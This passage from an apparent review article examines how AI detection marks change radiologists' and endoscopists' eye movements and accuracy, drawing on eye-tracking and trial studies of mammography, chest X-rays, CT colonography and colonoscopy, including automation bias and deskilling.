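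CT colonography is a CT scan of the bowel that readers can view as a flight through the colon. For *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015) made videos of 15 such flights, each with one polyp. Each video had two versions, one with an AI mark and one without. Forty-two readers watched both versions while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Because polyps move across the screen, the researchers measured how soon a reader's eyes began to follow the polyp.

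Readers looked at the polyps slightly sooner with the marks, after a median of 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58. They identified 87 percent of polyps with the marks and 74 percent without them. The marks also held the attention of the 25 inexperienced readers for longer, and generally affected their gaze more than that of the 17 experienced readers.

Since each video had only one polyp, which the AI marked, the experiment could not test whether readers overlook unmarked polyps. Readers also could not control the video's route or pace, so those who trusted the marks could not skip part of the colon or stop early.

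Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues, in *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, found that readers had looked at the polyp in 97 percent of the misses in these videos. The polyps that readers most often dismissed were less conspicuous than the others and smaller (5.4 millimetres across on average, compared with 8.2). Readers looked at these polyps for 29 percent of the time they were on screen, compared with 43 percent for the others, whether or not the AI was on. The researchers concluded that training should address readers' decisions as well as detection.

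Hardly any of these misses were search errors, compared with about half of the misses in Rubin and colleagues' lung scans. The difference is probably due to how much there is to search. A video of the colon shows one short stretch at a time, so a polyp is likely to pass close to the reader's gaze, whereas a small tumour in a mammogram or lung scan may be far from any fixation.

### Twelve radiologists reading mammograms

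*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) is the fullest account of how current AI affects radiologists' gaze. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists each read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer. They read the set first unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara, a commercial AI program.

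| | Unaided | AI on | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| ROC area | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

Coverage fell by about a seventh, while total reading time hardly changed. The radiologists spent more of that time on the cancers and looked at less of the rest of the breast. This resembles the 2012 letter experiments, in which marks also changed how people divided their time, while the total stayed similar.

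Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, explains that radiologists saw the AI's risk category for the whole examination as soon as they opened it. The AI's marks appeared only when they clicked a button. This may be why they did not reach the cancers any sooner, whereas readers reached polyps faster when marks were visible from the start.

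The thesis reports that radiologists covered 7.5 percent of the breast before clicking and 4.7 percent afterwards. Gommers suggests that this display preserved radiologists' own search strategies, but 7.5 percent is about a third less than they covered when reading unaided. They may have cut the first search short because they had seen the risk category or knew that marks were available. They may also have had less time to search before clicking, but the thesis does not report how long they waited to click.

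### Too few low-scoring cancers to test

The researchers analysed detection by risk category, not by whether the AI had marked the cancer itself. The category was based on the highest score, out of 100, that the AI gave to any region of the examination. None of the 75 cancers were in the lowest category, and only four were in the next one.

| Highest AI score | Cancers | Detected unaided | Detected with AI | Normal cases | Recalled unaided | Recalled with AI |
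|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 0 | – | – | 47 | 6% | 2% |
| 40 to 59 | 4 | 46% | 40% | 24 | 13% | 14% |
| 60 to 79 | 12 | 55% | 62% | 4 | 54% | 60% |
| 80 or above | 59 | 90% | 96% | 0 | – | – |

The radiologists detected more of the cancers to which the AI gave high scores and recalled fewer of the normal cases with low scores. They also read the lowest-scoring examinations faster, in an average of 20.1 seconds instead of 25.1. All of these women were healthy, so reading faster carried no risk of missing a cancer in this set.

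For the four cancers scored between 40 and 59, the 12 radiologists recalled the woman in 22 of 48 readings unaided and 19 of 48 with AI. The drop came from one 50-year-old woman with invasive cancer, whom eight radiologists recalled unaided but only four recalled with AI. Recalls for the other three cancers rose from 14 to 15. Four cancers are too few to establish a general effect, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

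The types of miss are also uncertain. The researchers set the boundary between recognition and decision errors at one second of looking. Applying the reported percentages to the total number of misses gives approximate counts:

| Misses in 900 readings of cancers | Unaided | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Search errors | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition errors | 50 | 24 |
| Decision errors | 94 | 81 |
| Total | 165 | 115 |

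Search errors fell by about half even though the radiologists looked at less of the breast, so the AI seems to have directed their eyes to cancers they would otherwise have overlooked. However, the shares of the three error types did not change significantly. Also, 71 of the 75 cancers had AI scores of at least 60, so these totals could hide an increase in search errors for the four with lower scores.

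Changes in individual radiologists' coverage are also weak evidence of harm. Coverage fell for ten of the 12 radiologists. The one with the largest fall, from 16.3 to 11.1 percent, detected ten more cancers with AI than without it. Across all 12, the per-reader results in Gommers give a correlation of only about 0.09 between change in coverage and change in sensitivity. Most of the cancers had high AI scores, so radiologists could increase their sensitivity by following the AI, even if they searched less thoroughly elsewhere.

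### Cancers that the AI missed

Two later experiments deliberately included more of the AI's failures. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which failed to mark the cancer in 14 of the 40 cancer cases.

For those 14 cancers, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided (ten cancers) to 39 percent with the AI (five or six cancers; P < 0.01). This 32-point drop is larger than the 25-point drop that Alberdi and colleagues found with film-era software, and here the same people read the same cases with and without the AI.

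The change in gaze was much smaller. On these cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it (P = 0.03), a difference of about one fixation in a 30-second reading. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers made less effort to search and so left lesions undetected. The AuntMinnieEurope commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* goes further and describes the AI as "closing our eyes".

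A decrease of one fixation is weak support for either claim. The fixation rate does not measure whether readers looked at the cancers they missed, and a small fall in the rate could accompany a large or a negligible change in coverage. The rates are also unusually low. Unaided readings in Gommers and colleagues' study averaged roughly two fixations per second, so the two research groups probably counted fixations differently.

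Some of the loss may have come from readers being more reluctant to recall patients. On the 14 normal cases with false marks, median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent, although false marks should if anything prompt more recalls. The software's scores may have contributed, since a mark with a low score can reassure a reader much as the absence of a mark can. The software marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 percent and one 10 percent. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

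Gommers describes the other experiment, in which nine screening radiologists read 150 mammograms under three conditions in random order: without AI, with marks that appeared on request, and with marks visible from the start. Both AI conditions showed the risk category immediately. The percentages imply that nine of the 75 cancers had no marks, so each condition included 81 readings of unmarked cancers.

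| Share of cases recalled | Unaided | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers without marks | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Normal cases without marks | 11.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Neither fall in the detection of unmarked cancers was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the two AI conditions is probably mostly chance, because the radiologist saw almost the same thing for these cancers in both. A low risk category appeared immediately, and clicking the button would have revealed no marks.

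Radiologists detected an average of 16 percent of the unmarked cancers across the two AI conditions, about 11 percentage points below the unaided rate. This is a relative reduction of about 40 percent, similar to the 45 percent in Taib and colleagues' study. The loss in percentage points was smaller than in that study because the unmarked cancers were much harder to detect, and radiologists missed most of them even without AI.

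The radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, so d-prime for unmarked cases was about 0.58 unaided and 0.60 with AI. On average, the AI made these radiologists less willing to recall women with unmarked mammograms but no worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. Nine cancers are too few to rule out a real loss of ability, but the results can be explained without one.

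The experiment did find a significant effect on cases where the AI was wrong. For the nine unmarked cancers and 39 normal cases with false marks combined, the ROC area was 0.383 unaided and fell to 0.230 or 0.213 with AI, depending on the display. An area below 0.5 means that radiologists found the normal cases more suspicious than the cancers, so they tended to make the same errors as the AI even without seeing its output. The drop shows that the AI's errors influenced the radiologists, but it does not separate the effect of missing marks from that of false ones.

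### Boxes on chest X-rays

In Matsumoto and colleagues' pilot, by contrast, the three radiologists looked at more of the image when the AI's boxes were on. Across the X-rays with a correctly marked lesion, lung coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points. The radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer and spent an extra 4.9 seconds on the image. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as finding lesions quickly and then checking thoroughly.

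Those averages cover only the correctly marked lesions. The accuracy results make it possible to compare the others too (the last row is calculated from each radiologist's total sensitivity):

| Lesions found, unaided → with boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 correctly marked | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| 12 on images with no marks | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
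| 12 with a mark only elsewhere | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |

Together, the three radiologists found 41 of 72 unmarked lesions unaided and 32 with the boxes on. The second radiologist accounts for the entire drop, finding only 2 of 24 with the boxes on, while the other two found slightly more than they had unaided.

The second radiologist followed the AI on most images, accepting eight of the 12 false marks on normal images and calling 47 of the 48 unmarked normal images normal, compared with 31 of the same 48 unaided. On images without marks, d-prime, a measure of how well a reader distinguishes images with lesions from normal ones, was about 0.80 unaided and 1.07 with AI. The radiologist therefore missed the lesions because of a much stricter threshold for reporting unmarked lesions, not a poorer ability to recognise them.

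The gaze data also show no sign that this radiologist searched less. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper lists coverage for the images with a lesion but no marks, although its labels for the two sessions appear to be swapped. With the labels corrected to match the main results, the second radiologist's median coverage rose from 41 percent with the AI off to 62 percent with it on, while lesions found fell from eight to two. Matsumoto and colleagues had usable eye-tracking for only eight of these 12 images, so this is one suggestive case, but it does show that readers can miss more unmarked lesions while looking at more of the image.

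### The order of the sessions

The mammography and chest X-ray results seem to conflict, which Matsumoto and colleagues attribute to differences in image type and task. The order of the sessions could also explain the conflict.

| | AI session | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues, mammograms | Second | Lower coverage |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Second | Fewer fixations per second on unmarked cancers |
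| Matsumoto and colleagues, chest X-rays | First | Higher coverage |

In all three studies, readers searched less in the second session, whether or not that session used AI. They may have been more used to the task or partly remembered the images. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that implicit memory could have affected their results. They cite earlier research that found no significant memory effect on performance, but memory could change a reader's gaze without affecting accuracy.

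The order of the sessions is unlikely to explain all of these results. The radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study did not read faster overall in the second session, but they became faster on low-scoring examinations and slower on those that scored from 60 to 79. A general practice effect would not produce this pattern, so the AI's scores influenced how the radiologists divided their time. The fall in total coverage is weaker evidence of an effect of AI.

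### More efficient search or a hidden cost

Gommers and colleagues interpret the fall in coverage as more efficient search. They liken it to the narrower search of experienced radiologists and point out that accuracy rose as coverage fell. But they warn that lower coverage could increase the risk of missing cancers that the AI fails to detect.

In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low because several studies have found AI to be as accurate as radiologists. This argument addresses how often the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, but not how much more likely a radiologist is to miss the cancer when that happens.

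The high share of targets may also have limited the effect, as it may have in the letter experiments. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, describes an editorial in which Jeremy Wolfe called for tests at realistic prevalence.

Data on where radiologists look, and whether they detect cancers the AI left unmarked, could distinguish more efficient search from two kinds of harm. Radiologists may leave too much of the breast unsearched, or they may search as before but dismiss what the AI has not marked.

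| With the AI on | More efficient search | Too little search | Stricter decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Falls mainly where cancer is unlikely | Falls where cancers may be | Need not change |
| Unmarked cancers that readers never look at | No increase | Increase | No increase |
| Unmarked cancers that readers look at and dismiss | No increase | No increase | Increase |
| Unmarked cancers detected | No change | Fewer | Fewer |

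Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities using total coverage alone, because it could fall when readers skip fatty tissue, where tumours are easy to see in peripheral vision, or dense tissue, where they are not. Researchers would need to map where coverage fell and check whether readers had looked at each cancer that both they and the AI missed. They would also need d-prime for cases without marks, since readers who look at a cancer and dismiss it may have become either stricter about what they report or worse at recognising cancer.

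Taib and colleagues' experiment included 140 readings of cancers that the AI had missed. At the median detection rates, readers would have missed about 40 of these unaided and 85 with the AI. If readers never looked at most of the additional cancers they missed with the AI, that would be strong evidence that they searched too little.

Gommers also recorded gaze in the three-condition experiment and plans to analyse it. The experiment included only nine unmarked cancers, but the radiologists completed the conditions in random order, so any consistent fall in coverage with AI would be much harder to attribute to their having seen the images before.

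## Endoscopists' gaze during AI-assisted colonoscopy

Unlike radiologists, endoscopists produce the image as they search. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while examining the bowel wall on a screen. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, polyps that can develop into cancer. Detection AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The box disappears when the polyp leaves the screen or the software stops recognising it.

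Every polyp is unmarked when it first appears, because the software takes time to recognise it. Troya, Fitting and colleagues measured this delay for 17 polyps in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022). The median was 1.16 seconds, but the five slowest polyps took between 3.3 and 6.03 seconds. An endoscopist who moved the camera away after two seconds would not see a box around any of those five. Whether a polyp gets marked therefore depends partly on how the endoscopist steers the camera.

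### Polyps that never reach the screen

A polyp behind a fold in the bowel wall appears on the screen only if the endoscopist steers the camera around the fold or flattens it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Lower Adenoma Miss Rate of Computer-Aided Detection-Assisted Colonoscopy vs Routine White-Light Colonoscopy*, note that screening may miss up to 30 percent of adenomas. Some of these never appear on the screen. Others appear but the endoscopist does not recognise them, and AI can help only with these.

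This puts a ceiling on the independent-detection estimate described earlier. If e is the share of polyps that appear on the screen, and r and a are the sensitivities of the endoscopist and the AI for those polyps, the estimate becomes:

**estimate = e × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − a)]**

With r at 80 percent and a at 90 percent, the endoscopist and software together would find 98 percent of the polyps that appear on the screen. If only 90 percent of all polyps appear on the screen, they would find 88 percent of the total, and even perfect software would raise that only to 90 percent.

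A randomised trial of 1,316 people in Italy and Switzerland suggests that incomplete exposure of the bowel wall limits detection in practice. All had AI-assisted colonoscopies, and for half the endoscopist also used a device that exposes more of the wall. MDedge reports that the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, was 49.6 percent with the device and 44.0 percent without it.

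AI could also affect how much of the bowel an endoscopist exposes to the camera. An endoscopist who trusts the software to find polyps might look less carefully behind folds, where the software cannot help. Researchers would have to measure exposure separately, because eye-tracking records where people look on the screen, not which parts of the bowel appear there. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could help by scoring how thoroughly an endoscopist examines the folds. Its scores for 103 videos correlated closely with experts' ratings (0.87).

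### Polyps on the screen that people miss

Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, studied why people miss polyps that are in view. Seven trainee endoscopists and four medical students, working without AI, searched still images containing 25 polyps. The images came from moments when an expert had only just spotted the polyp. Participants looked at each image for 12 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then had 10 seconds to mark anything suspicious.

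About two thirds of the misses (101 of 154) happened even though the participant had looked at the polyp. The counts also show how the two groups differed:

| Share of polyps | Trainees | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 49% | 35% |
| Missed without looking at the polyp | 14% | 29% |
| Missed after looking at the polyp | 37% | 36% |

The trainees found more polyps than the students because they looked at more of them. The two groups were about equally likely to look at a polyp and fail to report it.

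A single 50-millisecond fixation counted as looking, so some of these misses may have followed only a glance. Live colonoscopy also allows less time for each view, which could increase the share of polyps endoscopists never look at. However, the readers of CT colonography videos described earlier had looked at nearly all the polyps they missed.

The same 11 people also watched video clips containing 39 subtle polyps. The trainees found 30 percent of them and the students 15 percent, while a detection program found 79.5 percent, leaving eight unmarked. The participants did not see the program's marks. If trainees used the program and found 95 percent of the marked polyps but none of the unmarked ones, they would still find about 29 of the 39, compared with 12 unaided.

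### Eye movements with and without boxes

Troya and colleagues tested whether AI detection boxes change how people look at the screen. Their 21 participants, 11 experienced in endoscopy and 10 novices, watched 29 short colonoscopy clips twice, three weeks apart. One viewing included boxes from the March 2020 version of GI Genius, a commercial program. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but the software made false marks in all of them. Participants pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

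Some participants saw the boxes in the first session and others in the second. Practice is therefore less likely to explain changes in gaze than in the mammography and chest X-ray studies, where everyone completed the sessions in the same order. The researchers could analyse the gaze of 17 participants.

| Median | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Eye travel, all clips | 248.9 cm | 232.7 cm |
| Eye travel, clips without polyps | 369.0 cm | 329.8 cm |
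| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to report a polyp | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
| False reports across the 29 clips | 4 | 6 |

Eye travel, the total distance a person's gaze moves across the screen, fell with AI assistance by about 7 percent overall and 11 percent in clips without polyps. The overall fall was about 8 percent for experienced participants and 3 percent for novices. The number of polyps participants found and the time they took to report them did not change, although the software typically marked a polyp well before an unaided participant reported it. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants were no faster with the software because they had to check every box it drew.

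The increase in false reports suggests that participants accepted some of the false marks. They could only watch the clips, whereas an endoscopist can steer closer to a marked spot and inspect it, so the increase might be smaller in a real procedure.

Troya and colleagues thought that participants moved their eyes less because they were waiting for a box to appear. Such reliance could lead them to miss an unmarked polyp. But they may instead have moved their eyes less because they were inspecting the boxes. They looked at the false marks for about 44 percent of the time the marks were on screen. If boxes were visible for a quarter of a clip, participants would have spent 11 percent of the clip looking at them. If their eyes stayed still during that time and moved as usual during the rest, this alone would account for the 11 percent fall.

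Measuring eye travel only while no box was on screen would help separate these explanations. Clips without any boxes would be a better test, but every clip without a polyp contained a false box.

The experiment also does not show whether people miss more unmarked polyps when they use AI. Troya and colleagues do not mention any polyp that the software never marked. Participants found nearly all the polyps unaided, which left little room for AI to improve detection.

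The polyps that the software was slow to mark could partly test whether people wait for a box. Four of its five slowest were also among the five that unaided participants took longest to report, with median times between 5.8 and 19.2 seconds. If people do wait, turning the AI on should make them less likely to report such a polyp before the box appears. This delay might not show in the overall reaction time, which also includes polyps that the software marked almost immediately.

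### Where endoscopists look when they find more polyps

*Gaze patterns hold key to unlocking successful search strategies* (2018), a study of colonoscopy without AI, gives some idea of what a good search looks like. Lami and colleagues recorded the gaze of 18 endoscopists during real colonoscopies. According to NEJM Clinician, the endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses for the first two minutes of withdrawal, and the researchers divided the screen into nine squares.

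Endoscopists who found polyps in more of their patients spent more time looking at the outer squares (correlation 0.56) and at a U-shaped area around the lower part of the screen (correlation 0.62). The edges may matter because new parts of the bowel wall enter the picture there as the camera moves backwards. But with only 18 endoscopists, the correlations could reflect other differences between skilled and less skilled people. Ahmad and colleagues also mention a preliminary study that associated higher adenoma detection with looking at the centre.

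The EYE-SIGHT trial in Japan tested whether directing endoscopists' gaze to the edges of the screen improves detection. According to AGA's 2026 news report *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, researchers randomly assigned 400 patients to usual colonoscopy or colonoscopy with gaze guidance. Eighteen endoscopists performed the procedures. The researchers divided the screen into 25 squares and tracked the endoscopist's gaze. In the guidance group, a high tone sounded when the endoscopist looked at one of the 16 outer squares, and a low warning tone sounded otherwise. In the other group, the tone never changed.

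| | Usual colonoscopy | Gaze guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze in the outer squares | 25.8% | 33.7% |
| Adenoma detection rate | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Observation time | 8.0 min | 8.4 min |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because patients were randomly assigned to gaze-guided colonoscopies. The improvement was concentrated among endoscopists who had previously spent less than 26 percent of their time looking at the edges, as we would expect if the change in gaze caused the improvement. However, the endoscopists knew which group each patient was in, and the changing tones may have made them more alert. Guidance did not significantly improve detection of advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and hard to see.

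### Why less eye travel may not mean worse search

Eye travel does not measure how much of the screen a person examines. Someone who shifts their gaze 20 times between two spots 10 centimetres apart moves their eyes 200 centimetres but may see less than someone who looks once along the edge of the screen. During withdrawal, the picture also moves, so an endoscopist can see new parts of the bowel wall while keeping their eyes still.

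In *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) found that eye movements were shorter in more successful examinations. They reanalysed 158 colonoscopies that five expert endoscopists performed in an earlier trial of gaze guidance. An eye tracker recorded gaze position every 30 milliseconds, and the researchers excluded the time spent examining and treating polyps.

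| Average | Adenomas found (83 patients) | No adenomas found (75 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the gaze moved in 30 ms | 29.9 pixels | 33.3 pixels |
| Share of gaze along the bottom edge | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| Withdrawal time | 524 s | 461 s |

Ishibashi and colleagues found that gaze moved about 10 percent more slowly in examinations that found adenomas. In Troya and colleagues' experiment, participants watched the same clips with and without AI, so shorter eye travel also means slower average movement. The falls in eye travel of 7 and 11 percent are similar in size to the difference Ishibashi and colleagues reported. A fall in eye travel alone is therefore consistent with either a better or a worse search.

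Multiplying average gaze speed by withdrawal time gives a total eye travel of about 520,000 pixels in examinations where endoscopists found adenomas and 510,000 in those where they did not. The totals are close because their eyes moved more slowly but for longer when they found adenomas. Total eye travel would barely distinguish the two groups, although gaze speed and location did.

Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that slow eye movement may be enough because, at 30 pixels every 30 milliseconds, the gaze crosses their 1,230-pixel-wide screen in 1.23 seconds, well within the 2.97 seconds that Troya and colleagues' participants typically took to report a polyp. But one crossing covers only a strip of the screen. If an endoscopist can notice polyps within a strip 300 pixels high, covering the full height of 1,080 pixels would take four crossings, or about 5 seconds.

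Their results also do not show that slower eye movement causes endoscopists to find more adenomas. An endoscopist who finds one adenoma may search more carefully afterwards, and more of the patients with adenomas were men, who are more likely to have them. The gaze guidance may also have both slowed eye movement and improved detection in some examinations.

As with mammograms, the total matters less than which parts of the image receive less attention. Less looking at the edges would be more worrying than less eye travel between places the endoscopist had already examined. Troya and colleagues do not report how long participants looked at the edges, and their maps of where two participants looked during one clip are too few to establish a pattern. They also warn that trainees who learn with AI may never develop the habit of looking at the lower part of the screen.

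### Gaze during live procedures

Unlike people watching a clip, endoscopists can slow down, turn back or steer the camera towards something suspicious, so AI could change both where they look and how they steer. Eye tracking is possible during live procedures. In the pilot study *Measuring gaze patterns during colonoscopy*, Dik, Hooge and colleagues used a mobile eye tracker while 10 endoscopists each performed two colonoscopies.

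*Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides data for comparing gaze with and without AI. The researchers recorded the gaze of graduate students, nurses, and novice and senior endoscopists watching videos of colonoscope withdrawals. They also collected 80 segments from live procedures, 43 with AI and 37 without.

The live recordings could show whether endoscopists look at the edges less when AI is on, but they probably include too few unmarked polyps to show whether AI makes endoscopists miss them. If a fifth of the 43 segments with AI contained one polyp each and the software marked 90 percent of those polyps, we would expect only about one to be unmarked.

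Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands has completed another study of live procedures, called REVEAL. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI )Assisted Polyp Detection*, describes an observational study of 52 patients whose endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during colonoscopies with or without AI. The investigators do not appear to have published results. Because the study did not randomly assign procedures to AI, differences between the patients or endoscopists could affect the comparison.

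### What detection trials show about unmarked polyps

Zhang and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20 percent and reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55 percent. Most of the extra adenomas found were very small. Withdrawal took only nine seconds longer on average.

Some trials in everyday practice found no benefit from AI. In one with 581 people, reported by Medicom, the adenoma detection rate was 38.4 percent with AI and 37.7 percent without it. A trial among experienced endoscopists in German private practices also found similar rates, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes another trial that found no benefit, in people with an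 inherited condition that raises their risk of bowel cancer.

As in the mammography studies, a null result could mean that endoscopists found more marked polyps but missed more unmarked ones, or that the AI mostly marked polyps they would have found anyway. The adenoma detection rate cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it counts each patient with a detected adenoma once, however many others the endoscopist finds or misses.

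Suppose a patient has two adenomas, and the software marks one of them. An unaided endoscopist has a 70 percent chance of finding each. With AI, the chance rises to 95 percent for the marked adenoma and falls to 50 percent for the unmarked one.

| | Unaided | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the unmarked adenoma | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of finding at least one adenoma | 91% | 97.5% |
| Average number of adenomas found | 1.40 | 1.45 |

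In this example, the AI improves both of the usual measures even though the endoscopist becomes much more likely to miss the unmarked adenoma. The example assumes that finding one adenoma does not affect the chance of finding the other.

Tandem studies come closer to measuring missed polyps, because each patient has two colonoscopies in succession. The systematic review *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* reports that most calculate the miss rate by dividing the number of adenomas found only in the second examination by the total found across both.

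This miss rate could fall sharply even if endoscopists missed unmarked polyps more often. Suppose unaided endoscopists miss 20 of 100 adenomas, including 5 of the 10 that the software would not mark. If using AI reduced total misses by 55 percent, 9 would remain. All 9 could be among the 10 unmarked adenomas, compared with 5 without AI.

Recordings of tandem procedures could provide a direct test. Researchers could run the same software on videos of the first examination in both groups, but show its marks only to endoscopists in the AI group. They could then compare how often each group found adenomas that appeared on screen but that the software never marked. The videos would also show which missed adenomas never appeared on screen. The comparison would still leave out adenomas that both examinations missed.

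### Detection after AI is switched off

Endoscopists used to AI may also perform differently when they work without it. Worse detection then would suggest a loss of skill or a lasting change in habits. This is separate from the effect of a missing mark. With the software off, no polyp is marked, so the absence of a mark gives the endoscopist no information.

A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues found that the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 percent before endoscopists began using AI to 22.4 percent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study compared different periods, so other changes over time could have contributed.

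*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial of 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more did not decline significantly.

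| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced endoscopists while they used AI was statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of finding such a polyp after AI versus before ran from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

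The two studies also tested different situations. Budzyń and colleagues examined procedures without AI while the same endoscopists were using it in others, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after removing it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary, and that the shorter eye travel in Troya and colleagues' experiment could explain the decline that Budzyń and colleagues found. But Troya and colleagues measured eye travel while the boxes were on, so their result does not show that endoscopists keep searching differently once the boxes are gone.

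## Using AI as a safety net

AI works as a safety net if it catches some lesions a reader misses and the reader still finds everything they would have found alone. The second condition may depend on when the reader sees the AI's output.

| When the output appears | Misses the AI can catch | How the reader could rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| During the reading | Marked lesions the reader would have overlooked | Skim regions without marks |
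| After a full unaided reading | Marked lesions the reader overlooked the first time | Cut the first search short because marks will follow |
| Only if the AI disagrees with a finished reading | Suspicious lesions on images the reader called normal | Call an image normal sooner because an alert would follow an error |

None of these arrangements helps when both the reader and the AI miss a lesion. Alerts that appear only after a normal verdict also don't help when a radiologist recalls a woman for a harmless patch but misses a cancer elsewhere in her breast, although further tests might find it.

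Delaying the AI's output stops a missing mark from influencing the first search. But readers still know that the AI will check the image after them, so they can rely on it in advance.

### Searching less because marks will follow

Du-Crow and colleagues tested this directly in 2019. Fifty-two non-experts searched 100 computer-generated images for clusters of microcalcifications, both without AI and with it as a second reader. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of 48 participants.

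Before the marks appeared, participants covered less of the image than they did without AI (P < 0.001). Based on the test statistic, coverage fell by an average of about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes were normally distributed, roughly four in five people searched less when they knew marks were coming.

Participants found more of the marked clusters with AI, and their detection of unmarked clusters did not change significantly (P = 0.38). The coverage figure describes only the first search, but the detection figures include the second look, when people may have examined places they had skipped. The experiment therefore shows that people relied on the marks in advance, but not that this made them miss more clusters.

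Radiologists may do the same. The Dutch radiologists described earlier also looked at less of the breast before displaying the AI's marks than they did when reading without AI.

A shorter first search would also distort studies that count how many lesions a reader adds after seeing the marks. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers without AI. When they know that marks will follow, they find only 76 in the first search and a total of 84 after seeing the marks. The software would appear to add eight cancers, but the real gain is four. Du-Crow and colleagues warn that researchers should allow for this when estimating the benefit of such software.

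### Second-reader and concurrent use in CT colonography

*CT colonography* (Taylor, Charman and colleagues, 2008) compared second-reader use with concurrent use. Ten radiologists read 25 scans containing 69 polyps, then read them again six weeks later with the other arrangement. For polyps of at least 6 millimetres, the odds of detection were 1.5 times the unaided odds with second-reader use and 1.3 times with concurrent use. Concurrent reading saved 2.9 minutes per scan.

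When Taylor and colleagues included smaller polyps, the odds of detection in concurrent use were 0.76 times those in second-reader use (95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 1.01). The difference was not quite statistically significant. The unaided results seem to come from the first half of the second-reader sessions, when the radiologists knew that marks would follow. If they searched less because of this, comparing against these results overstates the benefit of both arrangements.

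A larger trial in 2011 avoided this problem by having radiologists read without AI on a separate occasion. Sixteen experienced radiologists read scans from 112 patients three times, in random order and at least a month apart. Half of the patients had polyps.

| Change from unaided reading, in percentage points | Second-reader use | Concurrent use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for patients with polyps | +7.0 | +4.5 |
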